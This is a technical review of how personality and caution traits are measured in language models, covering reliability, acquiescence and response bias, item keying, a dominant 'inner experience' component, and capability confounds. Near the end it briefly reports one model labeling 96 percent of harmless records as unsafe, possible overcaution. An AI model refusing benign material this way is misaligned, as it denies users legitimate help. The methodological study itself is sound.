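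The figures in the table also assume that a model's deviations on different items are independent, which they often aren't. All items usually share one set of instructions, and a model's reaction to that wording may shift every answer. If such reactions account for just 2 percent of the total variance, 300 items give a reliability of .56 instead of .90, and adding more items can't raise it above .60, because the reactions don't average out over items. Items that paraphrase each other cause a similar problem, because a model that reacts oddly to one will probably react oddly to the rest. Presenting the items in one conversation can also link the answers.

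More runs don't solve this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated judgments of whether answers were correct, under 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten judgments of an item by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments, because a model that misjudged an item once tended to misjudge it again. In the equation's terms, much of the apparent noise is a lasting model-by-item effect, which extra runs don't reduce.

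Kishore uses a simulation to show that agreement between repeated runs can overstate reliability. Three simulated models rated 120 texts by language learners under four wordings of the same instructions, so the texts were the subjects and the models were the raters. Repeated runs with one model and one wording agreed at .91 to .94, but the reliability of a single rating was only .74 once differences between models and wordings counted as error. Using five runs raised it to .78, while using one run with each of the four wordings raised it to .84. These numbers depend on the variances Kishore chose, but a researcher who gives models a questionnaire must also choose between more runs and more wordings.

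The other main result from Zierahn and colleagues is that four of the Big Five traits formed a single factor, with correlations of .92 or more. Noise limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate. If these are correlations between observed scores, the scores must be highly reliable, and the 3 percent contains consistent differences between models. If they come from a factor analysis that removes measurement error, the scores could be much noisier.

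Either way, the inventory hardly distinguishes the four traits. Campbell and Fiske warned about this failure of discriminant validity, which makes personality profiles nearly useless for comparing models. Suppose two traits have the same spread, each has a reliability of .95, and they correlate at .92. The reliability of the difference between them is then (.95 − .92)/(1 − .92), or about .38. A study could rank the models well on what the traits share and still not show which models are more agreeable than they are open.

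### Ten models and 74.9 million word ratings

The real differences between models might lie in the model-by-item effect, which averaging over items treats as a nuisance. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked ten open-weight models to rate 107,083 words on 14 psycholinguistic norms, which are scales psychologists have used to collect human ratings of words. The scales include how positive, exciting, concrete or funny a word is, and whether its meaning is more masculine or feminine. Each model rated each word five times per norm, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings.

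The word effect, on which the models agree, accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance on average. Model-specific reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9 percent, ranging from 4.8 percent for positivity to 34.0 percent for gender association. The remaining 51 percent combines noise and overall differences between models.

Kriegmair and Wulff call the word effect "Trait" and the model effect "Bias", which can confuse readers from personality testing. In that field the model effect is the trait score, the quantity behind the 3 percent in the 244-model study. When models rate words, one that rates everything as a bit more exciting than the others do seems only to use the scale differently, so Kriegmair and Wulff set the model effect aside and look for individuality in reactions to particular words. The same ambiguity arises with human raters. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions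 shape impressions from voices and faces* splits human ratings in this way and describes the variance from participants' overall levels as the harder part to interpret.

They also decided in advance that models would count as having genuine individuality if the model-by-word share was substantial and larger than the share of the model effect. The average result may not meet the second condition. The word effect accounts for 32.1 percent of the variation and the model-by-word effect for 16.9 percent, which leaves 51 percent for the model effect and noise. They describe the word effect as dominant. If that means no other component is larger, noise is at most 32.1 percent, so the model effect is at least 18.9 percent, which is more than the model-by-word share.

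Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether the 16.9 percent could be an artifact of the design. For each norm, they simulated 100 sets of ratings with the same word effects, model effects and noise but no model-specific reactions to individual words, then fitted the full equation to each set. The model-by-word share never exceeded 0.033 percent, so random variation between runs cannot explain the result.

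But the simulation does not rule out every habit of answering. If one model uses the whole scale and another stays near the middle, their averages may be equal, so the model effect misses the difference. The first model will still rate exciting and calm words further from the middle than the second, and the equation counts these gaps as reactions to particular words. A misread scale would have an even larger effect. In the prompt for arousal, 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm, and models may expect the opposite. If one model in ten reversed the scale, the model-by-word variance this created would be more than half as large as the word effect. Arousal had the second-highest share of all the norms, at 22.6 percent.

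A second test deals with this problem better. Kriegmair and Wulff removed the word and model effects, then used each model's deviations on 13 norms to predict its deviations on the remaining norm, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. They then made the same prediction from other models' deviations. A model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as other models' deviations did on average. With raw ratings, which mostly reflect what all models share, the ratio was only 1.16 to 1.49.

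The higher ratios suggest that each model's deviations contain something specific to that model, beyond a stretched or reversed scale. If models differed only in how they stretched or reversed the scales, each model's deviations would be multiples of the shared word effects. Regression can rescale multiples, so another model's deviations would predict about as well as the model's own, and the ratio would be close to 1. The ratios don't measure how accurate the predictions were, because a ratio of 2 could come from explaining 40 percent of the variance against 20, or 2 percent against 1.

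Gaps in vocabulary are a less interesting explanation that would pass both tests. A list of 107,083 words includes many rare ones. A model that mistakes the name of an obscure bird for a disease will rate the word as too negative, too exciting and too humorless. Its deviations will be stable across runs, specific to that model and coherent across norms, but they occur because it doesn't know the word.

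### Traits and fingerprints

Almost any stable difference between models can serve as a fingerprint that identifies them. Kriegmair and Wulff cite a classifier that could tell with 97 percent accuracy which model had written a text, mainly from characteristic phrases and formatting. But a trait has to rank models along some dimension and predict how they will act in other situations. Model-by-word effects average to zero across words for each model, so on their own they don't rank models on any dimension.

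Human research has a more modest name for such effects, "private taste". *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* uses this term for variance that comes from the combination of rater and stimulus, and "shared taste" for variance that comes from the stimulus. Few people would call a private taste, such as a liking for one singer's voice, a personality trait. In the word ratings, private taste makes up about a third of the systematic variance if the overall model effect is left out.

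A model's private taste in words could still contain a trait. For example, a model might rate words for dangers as more exciting than other models do, and words for pleasures as less exciting. Its average rating could match the other models', but its deviations would have a theme. A researcher could predict which new words will show this theme, score every model on it, and test whether high scorers decline risky requests more often. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the reactions persist when words appear in context and whether they predict behavior. Until that is known, "fingerprint" seems a safer term than "trait". In their earlier position paper, Zierahn and colleagues concluded that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of the six characteristics that the paper uses to define personality. The word ratings are good evidence for one of the six, differences between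 individuals, but that is not enough to establish a trait.

The 3 percent from the 244-model study has a different weakness, which is that it may partly reflect response bias instead of traits. It belongs to the model effect, so it does rank the models, and with enough items the ranking may be reliable. But a model that tends to pick high numbers will also pick them on the next set of items, and the reliability formula counts that tendency as part of the true score. Kishore simulated a similar problem by making the models reward longer texts in their ratings. Reliability was high and the averaged ratings correlated .88 with those of human raters, so neither check revealed the bias. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with text length. For personality questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between their 56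 models to response bias. If the same proportions held for the 244 models, differences in the traits would account for only 0.3 to 0.6 percent of the total variance.

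## Between-model differences that come from answering style

The best-known response bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Averaging over more items or runs doesn't remove such habits, so Meyer and colleagues used reverse-keyed items to separate bias from trait and estimated a bias share of 81 to 90 percent.

### One equation for trait and bias

They assume that every answer has the form

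$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here x is the answer of respondent i to item j, and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The trait level θ is on the same scale as the answers. The keying sign k is +1 for a forward item, where agreement indicates a high level of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The bias b raises or lowers all of a respondent's answers by the same amount, and ε is noise.

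For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. An anxious respondent gives the first a high number and the second a low one, while a respondent who favors high numbers gives both a high one. Over many items the noise averages out. The mean answers to forward items (F) and to reverse-keyed items (R), before any flipping of scores, are then

$$F=\theta+b,\qquad R=2m-\theta+b$$

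Half the difference between the two means contains only the trait, and half their sum contains only the bias:

$$\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. The model would look anxious on a questionnaire with only forward items, where it would score 4.2, and calm on one with only reverse-keyed items, where its 3.8 would be flipped to 2.2. With equal numbers of both, the bias cancels and the score is 3.2.

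The same logic gives a test for a whole population of models. If the models differ only in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the two means correlate at −1. If they differ only in bias, F and R rise together and correlate at +1. For a mixture, assume that trait and bias are independent. Bias enters both means with the same sign and the trait enters with opposite signs, so the covariance of F and R is the bias variance minus the trait variance. The variance of each mean is the sum of the two. The correlation is therefore

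$$r=\frac{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2}$$

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2}=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

A correlation of −1 means that none of the variation is bias, 0 means that half of it is, and .60 means that 80 percent of it is. Any noise left in the means pulls the correlation toward zero and the estimated share of bias toward one half.

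### What the test showed in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave their 56 models a 300-item Big Five inventory in which 40 to 60 percent of each trait's items were reverse-keyed. They presented each item in a fresh conversation and took the model's most likely answer. They then compared the answers with existing data from 20,993 people.

| Trait | Correlation of F and R, people | Correlation of F and R, models | 95% interval, models |
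|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | .73 | .58 to .83 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | .64 | .45 to .77 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | .81 | .69 to .88 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | .61 | .42 to .75 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | .68 | .51 to .80 |

Bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in people. In models, it would account for 71 percent even using the lowest value in the last column, .42.

Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. A model that always answers 5 has a trait estimate of exactly 3 and a bias of 2, so a few such models could inflate the result. Without these five, the correlations were .55 to .74, and the bias shares were still about 78 to 87 percent. Models misreading the negations common in reverse-keyed items could also explain the result, but no correlation changed by more than .08 when Meyer and colleagues dropped the negated items.

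A bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because the models' biases differ widely or because their traits hardly differ. Both seem to apply here, since the models varied widely in bias and their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Across the 46 open models, the correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25, depending on the trait, and none was significant. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because with so few models the 95% confidence interval around −.25 runs from about −.50 to .04.

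The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open models. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, but less strongly than those of the open models. Since this correlation is positive even with biases close to human size, the proprietary models probably differ very little in the traits themselves, though ten models are too few to be sure.

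When Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with an average human respondent, all groups of models looked more biased. They argue that this comparison is fairer because averaging removes noise from the human data. But averaging also cancels real biases that point in different directions in different people, so the comparison sets an unusually strict standard.

### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

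The inventory was part of a set of 29 instruments, which Meyer and colleagues define as scales or tasks that measure one trait or facet. Twenty-four of them concerned risk-taking and included behavioral tasks, such as choices between gambles. In these tasks, option labels can bias answers the way item wording does in an inventory. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that tends to choose risky gambles will make the same choices as one that tends to choose B. A task can distinguish these tendencies only if the risky gamble is sometimes option A.

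Psychologists usually check whether an instrument's items belong together by how strongly they correlate. Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell almost in a straight line as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose from none to half (r = −.95 for the models, −.41 for humans). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was .61 and Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of internal consistency, was between .85 and .96. Psychologists would normally take such values as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and on one behavioral task alpha fell to −.52.

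In the equation, two items with the same keying share both trait and bias, so their covariance is the sum of the two variances. After the researcher flips the reverse-keyed scores, the covariance of two items with opposite keying is the trait variance minus the bias variance. A balanced ten-item scale has 20 pairs of items with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so the average covariance is the trait variance minus a ninth of the bias variance. If trait differences are tiny, this average is zero or slightly negative, as Meyer and colleagues found.

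The pattern held under all ten ways of presenting the items, with correlations between −.83 and −.95, and for both small and large models. The evidence is slightly weaker than 29 separate instruments would provide, because at least 16 of the 29 are subscales of four questionnaires. In one of the gambling tasks, the labeling also coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a model that takes risks with losses but not with gains would look biased on that task even if it had no preference for a letter.

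A tester can therefore give a model almost any profile by choosing the items. On the 14 instruments with enough forward and reverse-keyed items, the profiles from the two kinds of items differed far more for models than for the average person. The mismatch was larger for risk-taking than for personality. Meyer and colleagues suspect this is because training data contain more about personality tests, including how people typically answer them.

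### What the bias is, and whether post-training causes it

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had reported the problem earlier, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They found that three assistants often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Their measure of "agree bias" is the average score on forward items minus the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items, which is exactly twice b. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Even GPT-4's value was higher than those of 89 percent of the comparison sample of about a million people.

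All three of those models leaned toward agreement, but not all models do. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reworded 3,394 English classification questions about legal texts and gave them to five models. The neutral version offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Others were phrased as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" All five models answered "no" to the agree version 29 to 187 percent more often than they chose the second label in the neutral version.

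The models seem to reject statements too often, whereas Braun concludes that they lean toward the word "no" whatever it means. In the disagree version, "no" means accepting the first label. Llama 3.1 8B chose that label 2,915 times in the neutral version but answered "no" only 1,390 times in the disagree version, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first label. Braun's percentages don't show this because they compare "no" with the second label throughout, even where it stands for the first. In German and Polish there was no consistent pattern. A researcher therefore can't correct for answering style by subtracting one fixed amount from every model's score.

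Meyer and colleagues doubt that these biases come from post-training, although it can make assistants sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. First, a sycophantic model should agree too much, but some models in their sample were above the neutral point and others below it. Second, a model that tries to make a good impression would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things". That moves the two means in opposite directions, so it appears in the equation as a difference in the trait, not as bias. They also rule out random noise, because each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size. It was more consistent within one questionnaire or one type of test than between questionnaires and behavioral tasks.

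These arguments rule out a single push toward agreement that affects all models equally, but different developers' post-training could still push in different directions, which would also produce biases on both sides. The direct test would be to compare base models with the assistants made from them, but all 56 models in the study were assistants. Meyer and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that they covered only personality and risk-taking, and that their equation has no terms for other answering habits, such as preferring extreme answers or the midpoint.

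### One component in 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety to religious belief, and looked for the dimension that best distinguished the models, without choosing a trait in advance. The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the next explained 12.0 percent. They interpret the first component as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experience. The paper has also appeared as *The Pinocchio Dimension*.

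Models with high scores on the component tended to agree with statements such as "I am confused about how I feel" (r = .80) and "I am always looking to find my life's purpose" (r = .78). To check the interpretation, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 questionnaire items on six qualities, including how much an item concerns inner life and how favorably agreement would portray the respondent. Plisiecki and colleagues then compared the ratings with each item's correlation with the component, for the 289 items they could match.

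Models that scored high on the component endorsed items about inner life more than other models did, but their tendency to endorse unflattering items was stronger. In a regression with all six item ratings, the standardized coefficient was .23 for inner life and −.41 for social desirability, so each effect holds when the other is kept constant. Whether an item was pleasant or unpleasant made no difference once desirability was in the regression. The component may therefore have as much to do with a willingness to admit faults as with claims of experience. The six ratings together explained only 22 percent of the differences between items, so most of what drives the component is still unidentified.

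A second piece of evidence comes from asking the models to answer as a typical human would. For the item "I can close my eyes and easily picture a scene that I have experienced", answers varied 13.5 times as much across models when they answered as themselves as when they answered as a typical human. This fits the idea that models differ in whether they treat such statements as applying to them. But the ratio was even higher, at 15.7, for "Is persistent, works until the task is finished", which hardly concerns felt experience. A high ratio may mean only that every model can predict a typical human's answer.

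### What the scoring leaves out

Plisiecki and colleagues computed a single score for each questionnaire, its first factor, which weights items by how strongly they vary together across models. Because this procedure doesn't use the questionnaires' scoring keys, it can't separate trait from bias as Meyer and colleagues did. If a preference for high numbers makes the items vary together, the first factor will measure that preference.

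It also discards everything after the first factor, so an inventory that measures five traits with 60 items contributes a single number. The direction of each factor is arbitrary, so a high score on a questionnaire's factor need not mean a high level of its trait. This doesn't affect the 47.1 percent, because reversing a score leaves the amount of shared variance unchanged.

Refusals are another problem. About 8 percent of all responses contained no usable number. The *Pinocchio Dimension* version of the analysis gave any model without a full set of answers to a questionnaire the average score for that questionnaire. Declining to rate its feelings may be the clearest sign that a model doesn't claim to have any, but this method gives such a model an average score.

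The component's negative end may also be partly a coding error. Nine of the 15 items most strongly associated with low scores, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", come from the BIS/BAS, a questionnaire about sensitivity to reward and punishment. It would be odd for models that report overwhelming emotions to deny being hurt by criticism. One set of instructions for the questionnaire, *BIS/BAS*, numbers the answers from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me", so a low number means agreement. Another, *BISBAS info*, reverses the numbering. Plisiecki and colleagues don't state which they used. If it was the first, the high-scoring models agreed with these items, and the reported contrast between inner experience and outward reactivity would largely disappear.

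### Is the component a bias or a trait?

The two studies could be describing the same effect. If models differ mainly in how strongly they favor high numbers, the first factor of most questionnaires will reflect this preference, so the 45 factors will be positively correlated across models and one component will dominate.

Some items contradict the explanation that the component reflects only a preference for high numbers. A questionnaire on emotion regulation contains two opposite statements about being upset, one about having "difficulty controlling my behaviours" and one about being able to "remain in control". A preference for high numbers would raise the answers to both, but the first correlated .81 with the component and the second −.63. Items about staying calm from two other questionnaires also had negative correlations. These examples come from lists of the most extreme items, so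 they are weak evidence about the typical item, but a preference for high numbers alone should produce almost no correlations as negative as −.63.

A real difference between models can also look like bias. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both presuppose that the respondent has feelings. A model that denies having any might answer 1 to both. The equation gives it a trait level of 3 and a bias of −2, the same result as for a model that answers 1 regardless of the item. Another model that adopts a human voice might agree somewhat with both and get a positive bias. These two models differ in how they respond to the items' content, but the difference moves F and R in the same direction, so the equation counts it as response bias. Balanced keying would remove it from the trait scores.

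So balanced keying would probably preserve the part of the component that makes models agree with one statement about self-control and reject its opposite, but remove the part that consists of accepting or rejecting all talk of feelings. One could test this directly by scoring the balanced questionnaires by their keys, computing θ and b for every model, and checking which of the two the component correlates with more strongly. Neither group reports doing this, though Plisiecki and colleagues have released 206,659 responses that would allow it.

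Such a test should also distinguish a refusal to claim feelings from a preference for certain numbers on the scale. A number preference should affect items about good manners as much as items about distress, and it should persist when a model answers as a typical human, because the scale stays the same. A refusal to claim feelings should affect only items about inner life and should disappear when the model answers as a typical human.

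Plisiecki and colleagues offer some evidence of the first kind. Models that scored high on the component gave higher answers mainly on items where disagreement between models dropped most under the human role. They conclude that the component isn't general acquiescence. The check is useful but not decisive, because an answering habit may most affect the items for which a model has no settled answer.

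The two studies may have reached different results because they sampled different models. Half of the 56 models in the study that found mostly bias had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, whereas most of the 50 in the study that found signs of content were commercial systems or large open ones. The proprietary models that Meyer and colleagues tested were less biased, so item content may affect answers more in the second sample.

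The component may be a real trait, or more than one, but the questionnaires were not built to measure it. A follow-up instrument, the *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, has two 24-item scales, and its developers have tested it on 41 models. One scale covers "unsafe" inner states such as distress and loss of control, and the other covers an inner life that assistants are allowed to claim. This division would explain why inner life and social desirability had separate effects in the three students' ratings.

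There is weaker evidence that the component is stable, as a trait should be. Plisiecki and colleagues repeated the questionnaires with instructions to answer based on the model's "functional analog" of each human experience. The models' rankings under the two sets of instructions correlated only .48. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 12.1 units and GPT-4o fell by 11.7, on a component whose full range was roughly 19. Such large shifts suggest that the component reflects a stance models adopt fairly easily. Nobody has yet shown that the scores predict what models do outside questionnaires, for instance whether they claim feelings in ordinary conversation. Whether it reflects a trait or a stance, the component would interfere with a study of caution.

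### Balanced items, flipped labels and bias terms

The simplest remedy is a balanced questionnaire, with as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. But true opposites are hard to write, since someone who doesn't like parties may not like solitude either. Human questionnaires with more reverse-keyed items also tend to be somewhat less consistent. Balancing also doesn't remove the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression, which affects the trait estimate itself.

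Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method that nobody has tested. The researcher keeps the wording of every item but reverses the scale on half of them, so that 5 means "strongly agree" on some and "strongly disagree" on others. Reversing the scale on all the items didn't help in their study, because the bias still pushed every answer in the same direction.

Whether flipping half the labels works depends on the kind of bias. Suppose the model from the first example still has a trait level of 3.2, and its bias of 1.0 consists of a tendency to agree (0.7) and a preference for high numbers (0.3). The table shows its score under each combination, after the researcher converts every answer so that 5 means a high level of the trait.

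| | 5 means "strongly agree" | 5 means "strongly disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| Forward item | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Reverse-keyed item | 2.2 | 2.8 |

With forward items only, flipping half the labels gives an average of 3.9. This removes the number preference but leaves the tendency to agree. Reverse-keyed items remove both, since the average down either column is 3.2. Flipped labels can therefore replace balanced items only when the bias is limited to numbers or positions. Using all four combinations also lets the researcher estimate the two habits separately. In choice tasks, the equivalent is to label the risky option "A" half the time and to vary its position.

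The third remedy is to include bias in the statistical analysis, as the equation does with b. In factor analysis, researchers add an extra factor that raises the answers to all items regardless of their keying. This works only if the instrument has both forward and reverse items. When every item is forward, each answer contains the sum θ + b, and no analysis can determine how much of it is b.

Even with suitable items, the analysis can fail. Sühr and colleagues tried to fit a factor model with an acquiescence term to 100 completed questionnaires from each assistant under each type of prompt, but the model never converged. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) reports that even a model without this term failed on roughly 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, producing impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution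 for GPT-4. Both studies used repeated answers from single systems. A panel of different models offers more variation but usually far fewer subjects, so the half-sum and half-difference of the means are probably more practical for now.

### How a shared bias can fake agreement between methods

Suppose a researcher measures caution with a questionnaire in which a high rating always indicates caution, and with a task in which the safe option is always B. Models that favor high ratings and later options will look cautious on both, regardless of how they would handle a real risk. The two scores will then correlate because of this shared bias.

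If bias makes up the same share π of the variance in both tests, trait and bias are independent, and noise is negligible, the expected correlation is

$$r=(1-\pi)\,r_\theta+\pi\,r_b$$

where r_θ is the correlation between the trait levels in the two tests and r_b is the correlation between the biases. Take a bias share of 85 percent, in line with the 56-model study, and assume that the biases correlate at .50. The second column below shows what a researcher would observe if the trait levels were unrelated, and the third what would happen if they correlated at .60.

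| Design of the two tests | No relation between trait levels | Trait levels correlate at .60 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias raises both caution scores | .43 | .52 |
| Bias raises one and lowers the other | −.43 | −.34 |
| One test balanced | 0 | .23 |
| Both tests balanced | 0 | .60 |

In the first row, the result is nearly the same whether or not the trait exists, and a study with only a few dozen models could not distinguish .43 from .52. In the second row, the only change is that the safe option is now labeled A, yet a true correlation of .60 appears as a negative one. Balancing just one of the tests prevents false agreement, but the bias in the other still adds variance, which hides most of a true correlation.

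The value of .50 for r_b is an assumption. Meyer and colleagues found that biases are more consistent between similar tests, so r_b is probably lower for a questionnaire and a task than for two questionnaires. High agreement between two questionnaires with mostly forward items is therefore especially weak evidence of a trait.

Using a language model to score behavior can introduce another shared bias, because the judge may rate caution by the same standard that the rated models follow. A researcher can check for this bias by having both people and language models rate the same texts, as Contreras did. If self-reports, AI ratings and human ratings have only one trait in common, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations. For example, if self-reports correlate .60 with AI ratings, and AI ratings correlate .70 with human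 ratings, self-reports should correlate at least .42 with human ratings. If the correlation is well below that, the self-reports and AI ratings share something that the human ratings don't.

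## Trait scores that rise and fall with scale and capability

Scores on two tests of caution can correlate across models because both depend on capability, even when neither test has response bias. More capable models may understand the questionnaire items better and also spot risky requests better. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) raises the same possibility for tests of persuasion. How much this matters depends on how widely the models differ in capability and on whether capability is one dimension or several.

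### The general capability factor

Models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical dimension, the general capability factor, accounts for most of the differences in their scores. Charles Spearman described a similar pattern in people in 1904, and psychologists call the general factor in people *g*.

Ilić and Gignac looked for the general factor in their 591 models, using 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged .73, compared with about .45 to .50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The mean loading, which is the average correlation between a test and the factor, was .81.

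Some of this strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 use questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so they share a method as well as any common ability they measure. Many of the tests were also very long, which makes scores reliable and allows high correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was .63.

More recent data show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above .76.

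Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the factor has since weakened. Krakauer grouped major models by release date and computed the first principal component of their scores on four benchmarks for each period. This component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models.

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
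| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the drop to models that reason at length before answering, which stand out more on hard mathematics than on recall. That is plausible, but the last figure, 64 percent, comes from four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give the first component between half and two thirds of the variance on average, so the figure is weak evidence for any conclusion. Krakauer also calls the results provisional because the samples are so small.

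When Krakauer pooled the periods, the first component explained more than 90 percent of the variance throughout. A pooled sample contains old models that do badly on everything and new ones that do well on everything. In a related analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent. Differences in capability can therefore create stronger correlations in a panel that mixes generations than in a panel of contemporaries. The 50 models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested come from different generations.

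### Capability and size

Among the models with known sizes, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of .54 between parameter count and the general factor, or .62 when they used ranks. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, leveled off between 10 and 20 billion, and improved only gradually from 30 to 80 billion.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and separated the general factor from abilities specific to each of six benchmarks. The general factor rose with the logarithm of parameter count, and this slope scored .97 out of 1 on an index of stability. A similar index for raw benchmark scores was only .53. Several of the specific abilities hardly changed with size.

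The ability to follow precise instructions matters for questionnaires, because they typically tell a model to reply with a single number. Apart from the general factor, this ability was almost unrelated to size, but it was much higher in models set up with a chat template, a standard format for conversations. Two equally capable models may therefore differ in how well they take the test, and adjusting for general capability won't remove that difference.

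Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the capabilities researchers extract from benchmarks are often just stand-ins for model size. The 591-model study doesn't support the strongest version of this claim, since its correlations of .54 and .62 mean that size accounts for only 29 to 38 percent of the variation. But Kearns is right that statistical methods borrowed from human testing don't account for model size, which has no equivalent in people.

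### How capability enters a trait score

The simplest way capability can affect a trait score is by helping the model understand the items. One question in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

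Reverse-keyed items can have the same effect on a questionnaire. Suppose every model has a caution level of 4 on a five-point scale, and half the items are reverse-keyed. A model that reads everything correctly answers 4 to the forward items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones, which are rescored as 4, so its overall score is 4. A model that misreads half of the reverse-keyed items as forward ones answers 4 to those, and its score falls to 3.5. The more capable model looks more cautious, though both are equally cautious. The effect seems small for simple negations, because the correlations that Meyer and colleagues found between forward and reverse-keyed answers hardly changed when they dropped the negated items.

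A model can score as safe on a behavioral test because it is unable to complete the harmful task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models in the paper's main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm and the second-lowest score on a test of scientific knowledge. Inability may not be the only reason for its safety score. On another test it labeled 96 percent of harmless records as unsafe, so it may also be overcautious, or it may just tend to answer "unsafe".

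More capable models may also give steadier answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a framework called PERSIST that covers 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the models answered a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy 250 times, each time with the questions in a different order.

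Larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. Their answers to a given question also varied less, but even above 400 billion parameters the standard deviation was more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The evidence on very large models is limited, because the comparison of sizes included only four models with at least 50 billion parameters, and only one, Llama 3.1 405B, with more than 400 billion.

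The two findings may have a common cause. All models could have the same typical profile, with smaller ones more often giving answers unrelated to the item. Random answers average 3, so they would pull every score toward the midpoint.

| | Typical answer | Average with 40% random answers | Average with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.5 | 3.90 | 4.35 |
| Psychopathy | 1.5 | 2.10 | 1.65 |

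The model that answers more consistently appears more agreeable and less psychopathic, as the larger models did in PERSIST. Consistency would be a less convincing explanation for these scores if small models gave consistent answers that were closer to the midpoint.

Extreme scores could also be the cause of low variation, as Tosato and colleagues point out, because they leave answers little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can be as high as 2 when answers average 3, but only about 0.6 when they average 4.9. Larger models may look steadier partly because their scores are closer to the ends of the scale.

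Consistency also does not simply increase with capability. Models answered less consistently when they reasoned first, apparently because they produced different justifications on different runs. Models below 50 billion parameters varied much more when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, while the four larger ones varied less. Putting each item in a fresh conversation should therefore remove some of the apparent effect of size.

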